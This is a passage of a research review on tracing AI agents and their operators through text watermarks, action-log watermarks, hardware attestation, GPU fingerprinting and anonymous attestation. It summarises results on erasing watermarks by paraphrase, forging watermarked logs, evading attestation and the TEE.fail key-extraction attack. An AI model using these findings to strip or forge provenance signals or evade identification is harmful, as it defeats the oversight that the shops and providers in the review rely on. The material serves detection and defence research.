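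| Luan and colleagues, VOW | 500 answers to questions | 1% false positives | Over 99% | Under 10% after an AI paraphrase |

In the last two rows, which are the best guide for reasonably long texts, the watermark is almost always detectable in the original and rarely detectable after another model has rewritten the whole text. Tamim and Khan cite a larger study, WaterPark, in which a single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for all ten schemes tested.

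Lighter editing does much less damage. When Luan and colleagues replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms, VOW still recognised over 85% of sufficiently long texts. Changing a token also affects detection of the tokens after it, because the detector uses the preceding tokens to work out which words were favoured. Versions of VOW that looked back at fewer tokens survived editing better. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI also found in tests that editing can weaken its watermark.

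### Marking the meaning

Some newer schemes put the signal in a text's meaning so that it can survive rewording. In Gumma and colleagues' SemField, the model writes 64 candidates for each sentence. An encoder turns each candidate into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The secret key sets a direction, and the software keeps the candidate that best turns the sum of the vectors so far towards that direction. A paraphrase has roughly the same meaning, so its vector is roughly the same.

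At a 1% false-positive rate, one version of SemField still detected 66% to 76% of watermarked texts, depending on the model, after an AI had fully rewritten them. The best of 12 older schemes detected 60% to 67%. When 80% of the sentences were deleted and the rest left unchanged, the same version of SemField detected 79% to 84%.

*PASA* (Ai and He, 2026) sorts tokens into four groups by meaning and uses the groups to place the watermark. It recognised 54% to 59% of texts after they were paraphrased, compared with 31% to 48% for the Kirchenbauer scheme.

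These are large improvements, but they may not transfer to agents. Writing 64 versions of every sentence takes a lot of computation. Gumma and colleagues tested models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that usually run agents. Ai and He acknowledge that PASA works poorly on very short texts, which are common in an agent's work.

### Whether removal is always possible

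*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) argues that a strong watermark, meaning one that nobody can erase without making the text worse, is impossible under two assumptions. The first is that whoever is erasing the watermark can judge whether an altered text is still as good an answer as the original. The second is that they can make random changes that often preserve quality and can eventually lead from one good answer to almost any other.

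Under these assumptions, a long enough series of changes produces an almost random good answer. A detector with few false positives cannot flag most good answers, so it will probably not flag this one. The remover does not need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The second assumption fails when a task has only a few good answers, because small changes may not lead from one to another, but such a task also leaves little room for a watermark.

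A better reply is that a remover who must keep the original meaning has less freedom to change the text. The argument requires only that the final text be equally good, so an essay could end up making a different case. Schemes such as SemField and PASA rely on the remover needing to preserve meaning. An operator posting fake reviews may not care which features each review praises, but one negotiating a refund probably cares what the message says.

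Ai and He prove how much a watermark can achieve when the remover may change the wording in any way but must keep the meaning. If the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the lowest possible share of missed texts is

Σ max(*P*ₖ − α, 0), summed over every possible meaning *k*

where *P*ₖ is the probability that the model's answer has meaning *k* and α is the permitted false-positive rate. With α = 1% and 50 equally likely meanings, each contributes 2% − 1%, so even the best watermark misses half of the texts. With 100 equally likely meanings, it could in principle miss none. If only one meaning is possible, as in an order for one pair of shoes in size 9, it misses 99%, which is no better than flagging 1% of texts at random.

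Even a removable watermark identifies text that nobody has tried to clean. Rewriting the text to remove the watermark requires another model, which may add its own. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chose every word. An operator with an unmarked model good enough to do the rewriting could often have run the agent on that model from the start, so the text would never have had a watermark to remove.

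### Forgery and false positives

A real watermark can appear in a message that no agent wrote. If a customer writes a complaint in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation is marked even though a person wrote the complaint and sent it. Anthropic says its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Anyone can also copy a marked passage into their own message.

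Luan and colleagues tested whether someone without the key could forge a watermark by learning from a detector which words the watermark favours. All 1,000 forged texts passed as genuine for VOW and for one version of the Kirchenbauer scheme, and 902 of 1,000 passed for another. The forged VOW texts read almost as naturally as genuine marked ones. The attack requires a detector that reveals information about individual words, so forgery is harder if the provider limits access and returns only a yes or no. VOW's privacy protection makes forgery easier, because a provider that cannot see the text cannot notice that someone is using the detector this way.

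Distillation may spread a watermark as well as a writing style. Tamim and Khan cite research showing that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up traces of the watermark, so a watermark test might identify text from a model distilled from Claude as Claude's own.

The rate of false matches varies widely between detectors. Tamim and Khan's detector wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%, while VOW's rate was 6 in a million. Among 100,000 messages written by people, the first rate would produce about 5,400 false matches and the second probably none. A scheme can also exceed its expected rate. In Luan and colleagues' test, one version of the Kirchenbauer scheme flagged 136 of a million unmarked texts, when it should have flagged about 10. Anthropic's public explanation of its watermark gives no error rate.

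Tamim and Khan conclude that the watermarking schemes they tested do not meet the standard US federal courts use for scientific evidence, mainly because the error rates are high and change with the configuration. The conclusion is reasonable for 50-token texts and the settings they used. Their courtroom example is less convincing. In it, a defence lawyer discredits the prosecution's evidence by paraphrasing a marked text and showing that the watermark has gone. But the original text would still carry the watermark, and paraphrasing it later does not change how likely it was to match by chance.

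## Watermarks in an agent's actions

A word-level watermark can disappear without anyone trying to remove it. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag #TravelInspiration". The harness turns this sentence into two commands, one to bookmark and one to add a tag, and passes on only the commands, so any watermark in the sentence is lost. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park et al., 2026) cites a survey in which about 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed only the agent's final actions.

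An agent often has several reasonable next steps, and a secret key can influence which one it takes. Someone with the key can look for that influence in a log of the agent's actions.

The simplest version uses a key to select a set of actions and makes them more likely, much as a word-level watermark favours part of the vocabulary. This can hurt the agent, because one poor choice may take several more steps to undo. Huang and colleagues tested such a scheme in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. The agent's success rate fell from 89.5% to 78.8%, and the average length of its successful runs rose from 19.7 steps to 26.1. AgentMark tries to avoid this by leaving the action probabilities unchanged.

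### How AgentMark works

Suppose the shoe-buying agent has four options on a page of search results. AgentMark has the model output a probability for each: 40% for opening a product page, 30% for filtering by size, 20% for searching again and 10% for reading reviews. The software then divides these probabilities among four overlapping groups, so that the actions within each group are equally likely.

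| Group | Chance of selecting the group | Chance this gives each action in it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 10% | 10% |
| Open, filter | 20% | 10% |
| Open, filter, search | 30% | 10% |
| Open, filter, search, reviews | 40% | 10% |

Opening a product page is in all four groups and gets 10 percentage points from each, which adds up to its original 40%. Filtering is in three groups and gets 30%, and so on. The agent then chooses as follows:

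1. The software combines the secret key with the context, meaning the step number, what the agent has just seen and what it did recently. This produces a series of random-looking numbers for this step.
2. The numbers select a group, with the chances in the table. Suppose they select the group of four.
3. Four actions can stand for the four pairs of bits 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the numbers determine which action stands for which pair. If the next bits to record are 10, and 10 stands for filtering, the agent filters by size.

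The pairing of bits and actions looks random to anyone without the key, so the agent still appears to open a product page 40% of the time. A verifier with the key also needs a log of the context, the stated probabilities and the action. The verifier uses the key and the log to recalculate the group and the pairing, then finds that the logged action, filtering by size, is paired with the bits 10.

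Smaller groups carry fewer bits, and a group of one carries none. This step would carry 1.5 bits on average. If the model gave one action a 97% probability and the others 1% each, the average would be 0.08 bits. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the agent's actions carried about 1.2 to 1.3 bits per step in ALFWorld and 0.49 in ToolBench, a set of tasks that agents solve by calling online services. A ToolBench task, with at most 10 steps, carried about 5 bits in total.

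Each bit that AgentMark records shows whether a certain selection of the identifier's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. This gives the verifier an equation, and the verifier can normally work out the identifier from any large enough set of these equations. AgentMark uses this method because a single missing step would leave a gap if it recorded the identifier's bits one after another.

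Extra equations also protect against false matches, because equations from an unmarked log usually contradict each other. In simulations with a 128-bit identifier, 0.4% of unmarked logs passed when the verifier had 8 more equations than bits. With 14 or more extra equations, none of 1,000 unmarked logs passed.

### What AgentMark costs the agent

Huang and colleagues found almost no cost. The success rate went from 89.5% to 89.3% in ALFWorld and from 59.9% to 59.7% in ToolBench.

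In *Is This Your Agent?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a worse result for AgentMark. On 40 customer-service tasks for a simulated shop, an unmarked agent succeeded 57.5% to 70% of the time, depending on how it stored past experience, while an agent with AgentMark succeeded 32.5% to 50%. The marked agent also did worse on telecom tasks, but about the same on tasks involving business records.

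Zhong and colleagues, who have a competing scheme, don't explain the difference. It may arise because AgentMark preserves only the probabilities a model states when asked, which might not match how the model would otherwise act. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents that stated probabilities did slightly better than those that didn't, so the effect may depend on the task.

Zhong and colleagues also found that AgentMark's verifier recovered all of the watermark's bits when it had the stored probabilities, but only 11.6% to 70.5% of them when it had to re-estimate the probabilities with the model. A list of the agent's actions, which lacks these probabilities, is therefore a poor substitute for the full log.

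### Missing and renumbered steps

AgentMark can handle missing records if the verifier knows which steps are missing. But the key for each step depends partly on the step number, so if someone deletes the third record and renumbers the rest, the verifier will calculate the wrong key for every later step.

SeqWM, a scheme by An and colleagues, uses the agent's last three actions instead of the step number. For each sequence of three actions, the key produces eight short lists of favoured next actions. The more lists an action is on, the more likely the agent is to choose it. If one action is on all eight lists and another is on none, the odds of the agent choosing the first over the second are about 7 times what they would be without the watermark.

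The verifier checks every run of four consecutive actions in the log and counts how often the fourth is on a list generated from the key and the three actions before it. It then repeats the count with 1,000 random keys. If the real key scores higher than all of them, the log is very unlikely to have matched by chance. Deleting one action affects at most four of these runs. SeqWM gives only a yes or no for each key, so every owner needs a separate key.

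An and colleagues tested SeqWM on three small models in ALFWorld, ToolBench and OASIS, a simulated social network. The real key scored higher than all 1,000 random keys in eight of the nine combinations of model and environment, and the ninth result would occur by chance about once in 100 tries. The ToolBench result must combine many tasks, because the watermark added about 217 matches to the count and a single task of at most six actions could produce no more than 24. They say that SeqWM preserves the agent's usefulness, but their main results measure detection, not task success.

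SeqWM's advantage depends on how the log has been altered. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of key on the same 50 ALFWorld logs, each covering one task of up to 50 steps. When 30% of the steps were deleted and the rest kept their original numbers, the watermark was detectable in only 2 logs if the key used the last three actions, but in 43 if it used the step number. When the steps were renumbered instead, the step-number key was wrong everywhere, while the key based on actions still worked.

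Longer logs partly offset the losses. *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) combined 20 ToolBench tasks in each log and detected a SeqWM-style watermark in 81% to 93% of logs after deleting 30% of the actions. This version of the watermark used only the previous action, so each deletion did less damage.

### Reworded observations and renamed actions

A verifier may have only a summary or reconstruction of what the agent saw. Huang and colleagues simulated this by having a model reword the observations in 134 ALFWorld tasks without changing the facts. AgentMark then recovered the right bits at only 16.8% of the marked steps.

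Ji and colleagues point out that the code for this test kept each step's key fixed. The bits changed because the reworded text changed the model's probabilities. In practice, the key depends on the observation and would change too, so the recovery rate would probably be lower.

Ji and colleagues' own scheme addresses a different change, in which actions are renamed in the log. If one copy of a log lists "find product" and another lists "search catalogue", a key that depends on the exact name will treat them as unrelated. They sorted 2,128 ToolBench tools into 100 groups by meaning and based the watermark on the groups. The table compares this with a SeqWM-style watermark that uses exact names. The ranges cover five models, and the false-positive rate is about 1%.

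| Change to the log | ToolBench, exact names | ToolBench, groups | ALFWorld, exact names | ALFWorld, groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 71–84% | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| Actions renamed | 5–17% | 49–66% | 0–1% | 92–97% |
| 30% of actions deleted | 81–93% | 45–59% | 90–94% | 65–79% |
| Both | 3–8% | 21–34% | 0–1% | 48–56% |

Grouping makes the watermark much more resistant to renaming but more vulnerable to deletion. On ToolBench, detection with grouping also misses some unaltered logs. The marked agent made the same choice as an unmarked one 72% to 83% of the time in ToolBench and 56% to 70% in ALFWorld. The paper doesn't report how many tasks the marked agent completed.

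The results of Ji and colleagues show that renaming defeats AgentMark only when the identifier is long, although they describe it as defeating AgentMark in general. Detection fell from 76.7% to zero with a 64-bit identifier and from 96.7% to 63.3% with a 16-bit one. The 16-bit result is still better than the 53.3% for their own scheme in the same comparison. It is also stronger evidence, because an unmarked log would match a 16-bit identifier much less than 1% of the time.

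### Forged logs

Anyone who handles an agent's logs can see the marked actions. With enough logs, an attacker might learn which actions the key makes more likely in a familiar situation, then forge a log that appears to come from the agent's owner. A shop that trusted the watermark could blame the owner for purchases the agent never made.

Rahaman and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 200 marked ALFWorld logs and had it alter 50 unmarked ones. For each of the four kinds of key they tried, the table shows how many forgeries passed when the verifier checked for a particular owner, and how many the verifier attributed to that owner when it chose among 256 possible identifiers.

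| What the key depended on | Passed the check for the owner | Attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and recent actions, similar to AgentMark | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Recent actions, similar to SeqWM | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| Meaning of recent observations | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| Meaning of recent observations and a new session identifier | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The last row is the researchers' own scheme, AgentAnchor. It gives each run of the agent a new public identifier, and the key for every step depends on that identifier. The attacker can still learn which actions the key favoured in old runs, but this does not help with a new one. The single successful forgery may have passed by chance, since the researchers made 672 such checks with a false-positive rate of up to 1 in 1,000.

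Rahaman and colleagues changed only the key and used AgentAnchor's own methods to mark and check every log, so the 17 and 9 are not success rates against AgentMark and SeqWM themselves. The attacker was also unusually well informed, because it had seen marked versions of the tasks it was forging.

AgentAnchor depends on the session identifiers being new and genuine. When the attacker had already seen marked logs from the same sessions, 44 of 50 forgeries passed and the verifier attributed 25 to the owner. Rahaman and colleagues suggest that the verifier or the marketplace could issue and record the identifiers. An intermediary can still hide a genuine log's origin by removing or replacing the session identifier, which made the watermark undetectable in all 50 logs.

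On unaltered logs, AgentAnchor detected the watermark in 47 of 50 ALFWorld tasks but only 17 of 30 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In WebShop, the agent's search queries carried no signal, and many logs had too few marked choices. When the verifier combined five logs at a time, it identified the owner of every group in both environments. It identified the owner of only 1 of 10 ALFWorld groups after random reordering, and of none after renaming. The researchers do not claim that marked agents complete as many tasks as unmarked ones.

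Ji and colleagues also studied forgery and found that every forgery passed when the groups of actions were public. Using secret, finely divided groups reduced the pass rate to about 1%, close to the rate of false matches. This defence works only against forgers who choose new actions. Forged logs assembled from the owner's recorded steps passed 76% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 88% to 98% for the owner's genuine logs.

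### Who would use one

In all these schemes, the party that wants to prove ownership also controls how the agent chooses its actions. Many of the researchers want to help companies show that someone has copied their agents. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) applies the idea to logs that a company uses as training data. The method adds a secret phrase to some of the logs, along with harmless actions such as checking that a file exists just after creating it. If a rival's model makes the same unnecessary check more often when the phrase appears, it has probably learned from those logs.

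The operator of a banned shoe-buying agent has no such reason to be recognisable. If that operator did use an action watermark, the watermark could in principle persist through a change of account, IP address and even model, because the key belongs to the operator's own software. But the operator could change the key or turn the watermark off at any time.

Zhong and colleagues' scheme has the same limitation. It puts the identifier in the wording of the sentence that the model writes before the action and leaves the action unchanged, so the identifier doesn't reach a shop that receives only clicks. The scheme recovered 94.8% of the bits on average, and the agents' success rates were mostly close to those of unmarked ones.

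### Whether a provider could add the signal

A model provider has more reason than the operator to make an agent traceable. Its model already generates the tokens that name a tool, and the harness often sends the provider a list of the available tools. The provider could therefore use a key to bias the choice of tool without asking the operator, although the harness would still decide how to act on the model's output. None of the papers behind these four schemes tests this arrangement.

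The provider could use such a signal to find which account to look up. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a string in what the agent reads for the same purpose. A watermark containing an account number would also work if the investigator could read it from the shop's records.

The shop's records of page requests, clicks and an order are unlikely to be enough to detect a watermark. AgentMark requires the observations and probabilities at every step, and AgentAnchor also requires the list of available actions and the session identifier. SeqWM does not need probabilities, but it needs the actions in order and the options available at each step. Someone would have to work out which tool call produced each click, then combine the result with the provider's log. That log would normally include the account already, so for a single purchase they might be able to find the session from the time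 and order details, without a watermark.

A purchase also has few steps in which to encode an account number. If the agent buys the shoes in five steps and each carries 0.49 bits, as in ToolBench, the purchase carries about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish five or six accounts. A provider with a million customers would need 20 bits to tell them apart and another 14 to keep false matches rare, which would take about 70 steps. Giving each customer a separate SeqWM key would not avoid the problem, because false matches would increase with the number of keys, as they do for text watermarks.

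Even if a watermark specific to each account worked perfectly, it would change when the operator opened a new account. If the provider used a single key for all customers, the watermark would identify only the provider, as Claude's text watermark does. To give an operator's old and new accounts the same mark, the provider would already have to know that they belonged to the same operator.

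## Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation uses a key inside a chip to sign a statement about a machine and the software running on it. The manufacturer puts the key there and the chip never releases it, so it is harder to replace than a watermarking key, which an operator can replace by changing a setting in the agent's software. If a shop could get a signed statement from the agent's computer, it might recognise the machine after the operator had changed accounts, cards and IP addresses.

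### How attestation works

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, describes the standard roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence, and a relying party, such as the shop, decides what to do with the result. With a typical security chip, the steps are:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret in the chip and issues a certificate for a key that depends on it.
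2. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each piece of software before running it. A hash is a short code that changes if the software changes at all. The chip adds each hash to a register:

   new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the software)

   where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values together. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so the final value depends on everything that loaded and in what order.
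3. The shop sends a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
4. The chip signs a report containing the register values and the nonce.
5. The verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer and makes sure that nobody has revoked them. It then compares the nonce and the register values with the ones it expects.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a report, change the software and send the old report again.

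Sokolov tested a version where the report also covers a record of what an agent did. The verifier accepted a good report and flagged one from a machine whose model measurement had changed. It rejected an old report sent in response to a new nonce, and a valid report attached to a false record. The test simulated the security chip in software and used a placeholder for the model's hash, so it shows that the protocol works as designed but doesn't show how well real hardware would resist an attack.

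A register value is useful only if the verifier knows what to compare it with. Google's tutorial *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* shows customers who rent protected machines how to check the firmware against values that Google has signed and published. A match shows that the machine started with Google's firmware, but not that the firmware is safe. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, points out that outsiders cannot audit the firmware because Google has not released the source code.

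Nobody publishes an expected value for an operator's private harness, but if the measurement covers the harness, the value could itself work as an identifier. An operator who started the same software on another machine of the same type would produce the same value, at least until the next update.

### Laptops, servers and GPUs

| Hardware | What it protects | What its report covers |
|---|---|---|
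| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in most recent PCs | Its own keys | Software that loaded as the machine started |
| Trusted execution environment (TEE) on a server processor, such as Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | The memory of a program or a whole virtual machine | The processor, its firmware and the software loaded into the environment |
| Nvidia confidential computing | Work on a data-centre GPU | The GPU's identity, firmware and configuration |

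A TPM stops people from copying its keys, but it does not isolate the other software on the machine, so someone with administrator rights may be able to alter an agent after it has started. A TEE encrypts memory so that even the cloud provider's operating system cannot read it.

Rented machines can also have a virtual TPM, which is software. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* distinguishes between reports from Google's virtual TPM and reports signed by AMD or Intel hardware. A shop that accepts the virtual TPM's report relies on Google rather than on a chip manufacturer.

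Attesting the operator's machine could show which harness is running, but the provider would have to attest its own servers to show which model answered.

### What a valid report leaves open

If the keys are still secret, a valid report is strong evidence that a genuine device is running certain software. It doesn't show who owns or rents the device. The shop would get an equally valid report whether the operator had told the agent to buy one pair of shoes or fifty. Sokolov points out that even a perfect check of the machine cannot show that anyone approved what the agent did.

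The attestation report can still show that two visits came from the same processor. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel, AMD and Arm each provide an identifier unique to the processor, either in the report or in the accompanying certificates. Sakurai calls this the chip ID. It stays the same when security updates change the attestation keys.

| What the operator changes | Chip ID | What could still link the visits |
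|---|---|---|
| Account, card, IP address or browser | Same | The chip ID |
| Harness or model | Same | The chip ID, although the software measurement may change |
| Rented machine, same cloud company | Usually different | The cloud company's customer records |
| Cloud company | Different | Records from both companies, if they match |
| Stops sending reports | None | Nothing from attestation |

For a server in the operator's own office, the chip ID is close to what the shop needs. In a cloud data centre, several customers can share one processor, and others may use it the next day, so blocking a chip ID can also block other customers, just as blocking a shared IP address can.

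An operator can avoid the match by moving the agent to another machine, without attacking the hardware. An operator who owns the machine has to buy or borrow another, but one who rents can usually get a replacement in minutes.

Refusing to attest is easier still. An ordinary web order does not include an attestation report, and the shop cannot force a machine to produce one. The shop could require a report from everyone, but it would lose customers whose devices cannot provide one. It could instead offer a higher purchase limit to agents that attest. A banned operator who refused would not get the higher limit, but the refusal would not reveal who they were.

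### Cloud rental records

Google now connects attestation reports to its own records in two ways. Anyone can look up an Intel chip ID in a public registry and learn whether the chip belongs to Google, roughly where it is and when Google last set up the processor's attestation certificates. Each report also contains a hash computed from the customer's project number, the zone and the number of the rented machine.

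The shop sees only a hash of the three details, so it can check them if the operator supplies them but cannot read them from the report. Two machines in the same project produce unrelated hashes because their machine numbers differ. Google knows all three details, so it could presumably match a hash to a project and then to the customer who pays for it. An investigator with Google's help might therefore link orders from ten machines to one customer.

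Google could often find the same customer from an IP address and an exact time. The attestation adds evidence that a particular rented machine produced the report, which is useful if several machines share an address.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates cloud billing and usage records as monitoring that is already deployable. These records cover hardware type, hours of use and network traffic. Each provider has only its own records, and nobody has them for machines that operators run themselves. Ansari also warns that a customer refused by one provider can divide the work among several others. Whether a billing account can be traced to a real person depends on how the provider checked the customer's identity.

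### TEE.fail

Attestation depends on the keys staying inside the hardware. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name, disclosed in October 2025, that extracted these keys. The attack required physical access to the machine and equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The Intel machines attacked had "UpToDate" status, which means fully trustworthy in Intel's attestation system.

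Chuang and colleagues could use the stolen keys to sign reports for unprotected software. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work outside a protected environment, and could present a genuine Nvidia report from another computer as their own. They extracted signing keys from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newer servers.

Someone who steals a chip's key can make false statements about the software, but the manufacturer's certificate still ties the key to that chip. Sakurai relies on this link to catch forged reports, which still lead back to the original chip ID. But the thief can also use the key to make any number of other machines appear to be the same one. If the key came from someone else's server, the shop could blame the server's owner for an order they didn't place.

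Intel and AMD both treat attacks of this type as outside the protection their products promise. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's earlier position on physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that physical access is exactly the threat this hardware is supposed to address.

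The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents a server in a guarded data centre and mainly worries about other software on it. It is much less helpful to a shop checking an operator's own machine, because the person the shop doesn't trust is also the person with the most physical access. Chuang and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in blockchain networks, many of which accepted any machine with a valid report, wherever it was.

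### Changes since the attack

Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix current processors with an update, and as of 2026 Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic. The response has therefore mostly been to check where a machine is and who looks after it. According to the Ritual developer's review, every blockchain network that published a response either already had admission rules beyond attestation or added them.

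*Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends that a neutral third party host the machine, because a party with a reason to cheat should not have physical access to it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) argues that a cloud company can fill this role because it would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering with a customer's machine than it could gain. This economic assumption may not hold if a government compels the company to cooperate, a possibility the Ritual developer's review discusses at length.

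Flashbots, an Ethereum infrastructure company, has added Google's registry to its verification software so that users can tell whether a protected machine is in a Google data centre.

Intel is developing a more general system. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's community forum, announced the first version of a tool for creating these statements. So far, the tool supports extracting the machine identifiers. A factory reset gives the machine a new identifier and invalidates the old statement, which is useful after someone steals a key but means the identifier is not permanent.

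Sakurai's system, TEE Anchor, covers Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation signs a certificate for the chip ID of each machine it manages, and the verifier checks that the attestation report contains the same ID. This prevents an attacker from combining the organisation's certificate with a report from their own machine. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel hardware. When the organisation sells a server, it has to revoke the certificate, or the machine will still appear to be under the organisation's control.

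All of these systems identify the company that looks after the machine, not the customer who rents it.

### Agent keys that stay in the hardware

Attestation can also help a service recognise an agent whose operator wants it to be recognised. Many agents now use long-lived keys that anyone can copy and use elsewhere. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to tools, which found that 53% relied on such keys or similar tokens. A key that never leaves a chip would be much harder to steal.

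Ganesan's design, from November 2026, adapts passkeys, which let people log in with a key stored on their device. Passkeys require a person to approve each log-in, so an agent cannot use them alone. In the new design, a separate program holds the agent's keys in secure hardware and works as follows:

1. The program creates a key for one service, such as the shoe shop, and provides attestation that the key is in secure hardware.
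2. The operator uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which sets out what the agent may do and for how long. It might allow the agent to order one pair of shoes by Friday but require approval for the payment.
3. Before each request, the program checks the mandate. It then signs the action along with the shop's address, a fresh challenge and a counter.
4. If the mandate requires approval, the operator receives a description of that exact action on their phone and approves it with the passkey.

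The harness takes the shop's address from the live connection, so a malicious page cannot trick the model into requesting a signature for a different site. If the counter fails to increase, the shop treats this as a sign of cloning and revokes the key.

The program converts manufacturers' reports into four levels, so services would not have to understand every manufacturer's reports. The levels range from AL0, for keys in ordinary software, to AL3, for a protected environment that also isolates the agent. A laptop with a TPM would typically reach AL2. A shop could accept AL1 for browsing and require AL2 for purchases.

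Ganesan has not built a full version and reports no measurements. The design also does little against an operator who wants to avoid recognition. It assumes that no attacker has administrator rights on the laptop, but an operator normally has them on their own machine. A laptop key lasts until the mandate expires or someone revokes it, and a cloud key lasts for one task. An agent that moves from a laptop to the cloud gets a new key. Every key belongs to the operator's account at the service, which persists when the keys change, but a banned operator would open a new account.

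### Recognising a GPU by its timing

Some researchers try to identify a chip without using its keys. Two GPUs of the same model have small physical differences that can affect how long each part of the chip takes to reach memory. A program can measure the delays and use the pattern as a fingerprint.

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, ran an Nvidia RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and measured its pattern about once a minute. Every pattern was almost identical to the first, with a correlation of at least 0.9997. Their classifier also told two GPUs apart with 100% accuracy, but the GPUs were different products with different numbers of processing units, so the result does not show that the method can separate two RTX 5090s.

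*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) made the harder comparison, between two GPUs of the same model. Their average delays differed by only 0.28 clock cycles, but a classifier told them apart every time by the pattern of delays across each chip. Part of the difference may come from manufacturing, since each L40 has two of its 144 processing units disabled, and which two can vary. The GPUs also used different drivers, which could have contributed. Two devices are too few to estimate how often the method would mistake one GPU for another among thousands.

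*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) reports the largest of these tests, which took 20 measurements from each of 24 Nvidia H200s. Measurements from the same GPU were generally much closer to each other than to those from other GPUs, but occasionally they were quite different. A shop that required a close match would therefore sometimes fail to recognise a returning machine.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) uses tiny rounding differences in a GPU's calculations, which identify the GPU's model but cannot distinguish between two GPUs of the same model.

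These methods suit a customer who rents a GPU and wants to check that the cloud company has not swapped it. The customer can run a test program on the GPU, but the shop cannot. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that whoever controls the machine can refuse to run the test, and they consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger where it is available. Even a perfect GPU fingerprint would do little to identify an agent that uses a hosted model, because the GPU belongs to the provider and many customers share it.

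A website can take some timing measurements through a visitor's browser. *CPU-Auth* (2026) times the main processor. It also describes DrawnApart, an earlier method that times the graphics processor so that a website can track a browser by its other attributes for longer. Such a method might help the shop recognise a banned operator's laptop.

### Anonymous attestation

A chip ID that lets one shop recognise a returning machine also lets different services track that machine by comparing records. Agent Authenticator uses a different key for each service, but the attestation behind those keys can still link them. Sending only the level, such as AL2, reduces the risk. Ganesan acknowledges the problem and leaves a fuller solution to future work.

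One such solution is Direct Anonymous Attestation, a method that lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. The issuer, usually the manufacturer, gives each chip a credential for a secret number *f*. The chip then proves that it holds a valid credential without showing the credential or *f*. It can also send a pseudonym

*N* = *B*^*f*

where *B* is a number that the two sides agree on. The calculation uses a type of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out *f* from *B* and *N*.

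The choice of *B* determines who can link the visits. If the shoe shop always uses a *B* calculated from its own name, the same chip produces the same pseudonym each time, so the shop could recognise a banned operator's laptop under a new account. A bookshop would use a different *B* and get a different pseudonym, so the two shops could not tell that both came from one laptop. If the chip uses a new random *B* for every visit, even the shoe shop cannot link its visits.

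A fixed *B* for each shop would give the shoe shop most of what it needs without creating an identifier that works across the web. However, shops could not share a list of banned machines. The pseudonym also has the same limits as a chip ID when the operator changes machines or shares a cloud processor with other customers.

TEE.fail makes the choice harder because Google's registry and TEE Anchor need the chip ID, which anonymous attestation hides, to check who looks after a machine. Anonymity can also conceal the use of a stolen key. If a thief used one chip's secret *f* on 500 machines with a random *B* each time, the shop would see 500 valid reports with no sign of a common source. With a fixed *B*, it would see the same pseudonym 500 times. The reports would pass unless investigators recovered the stolen *f*, which would let services calculate *B*^*f* and reject any report with that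 pseudonym.

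## Identifiers tied to a legally responsible person

A pseudonym that a chip calculates lasts only as long as the operator keeps the machine. An issuer could instead tie identifiers to people and companies and limit how many each can have. If the shoe shop accepted only agents with such an identifier, a banned operator could not return just by changing accounts, browsers or computers. The shop would not need to recognise the agent from its traces, but someone would have to check who the operator was and whether they had registered before.

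### Why free identifiers cause trouble

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people can change names freely. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round. If both players in a pair cooperate, they get 1 point each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can see the history of every name. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leaves and newcomers replace them.

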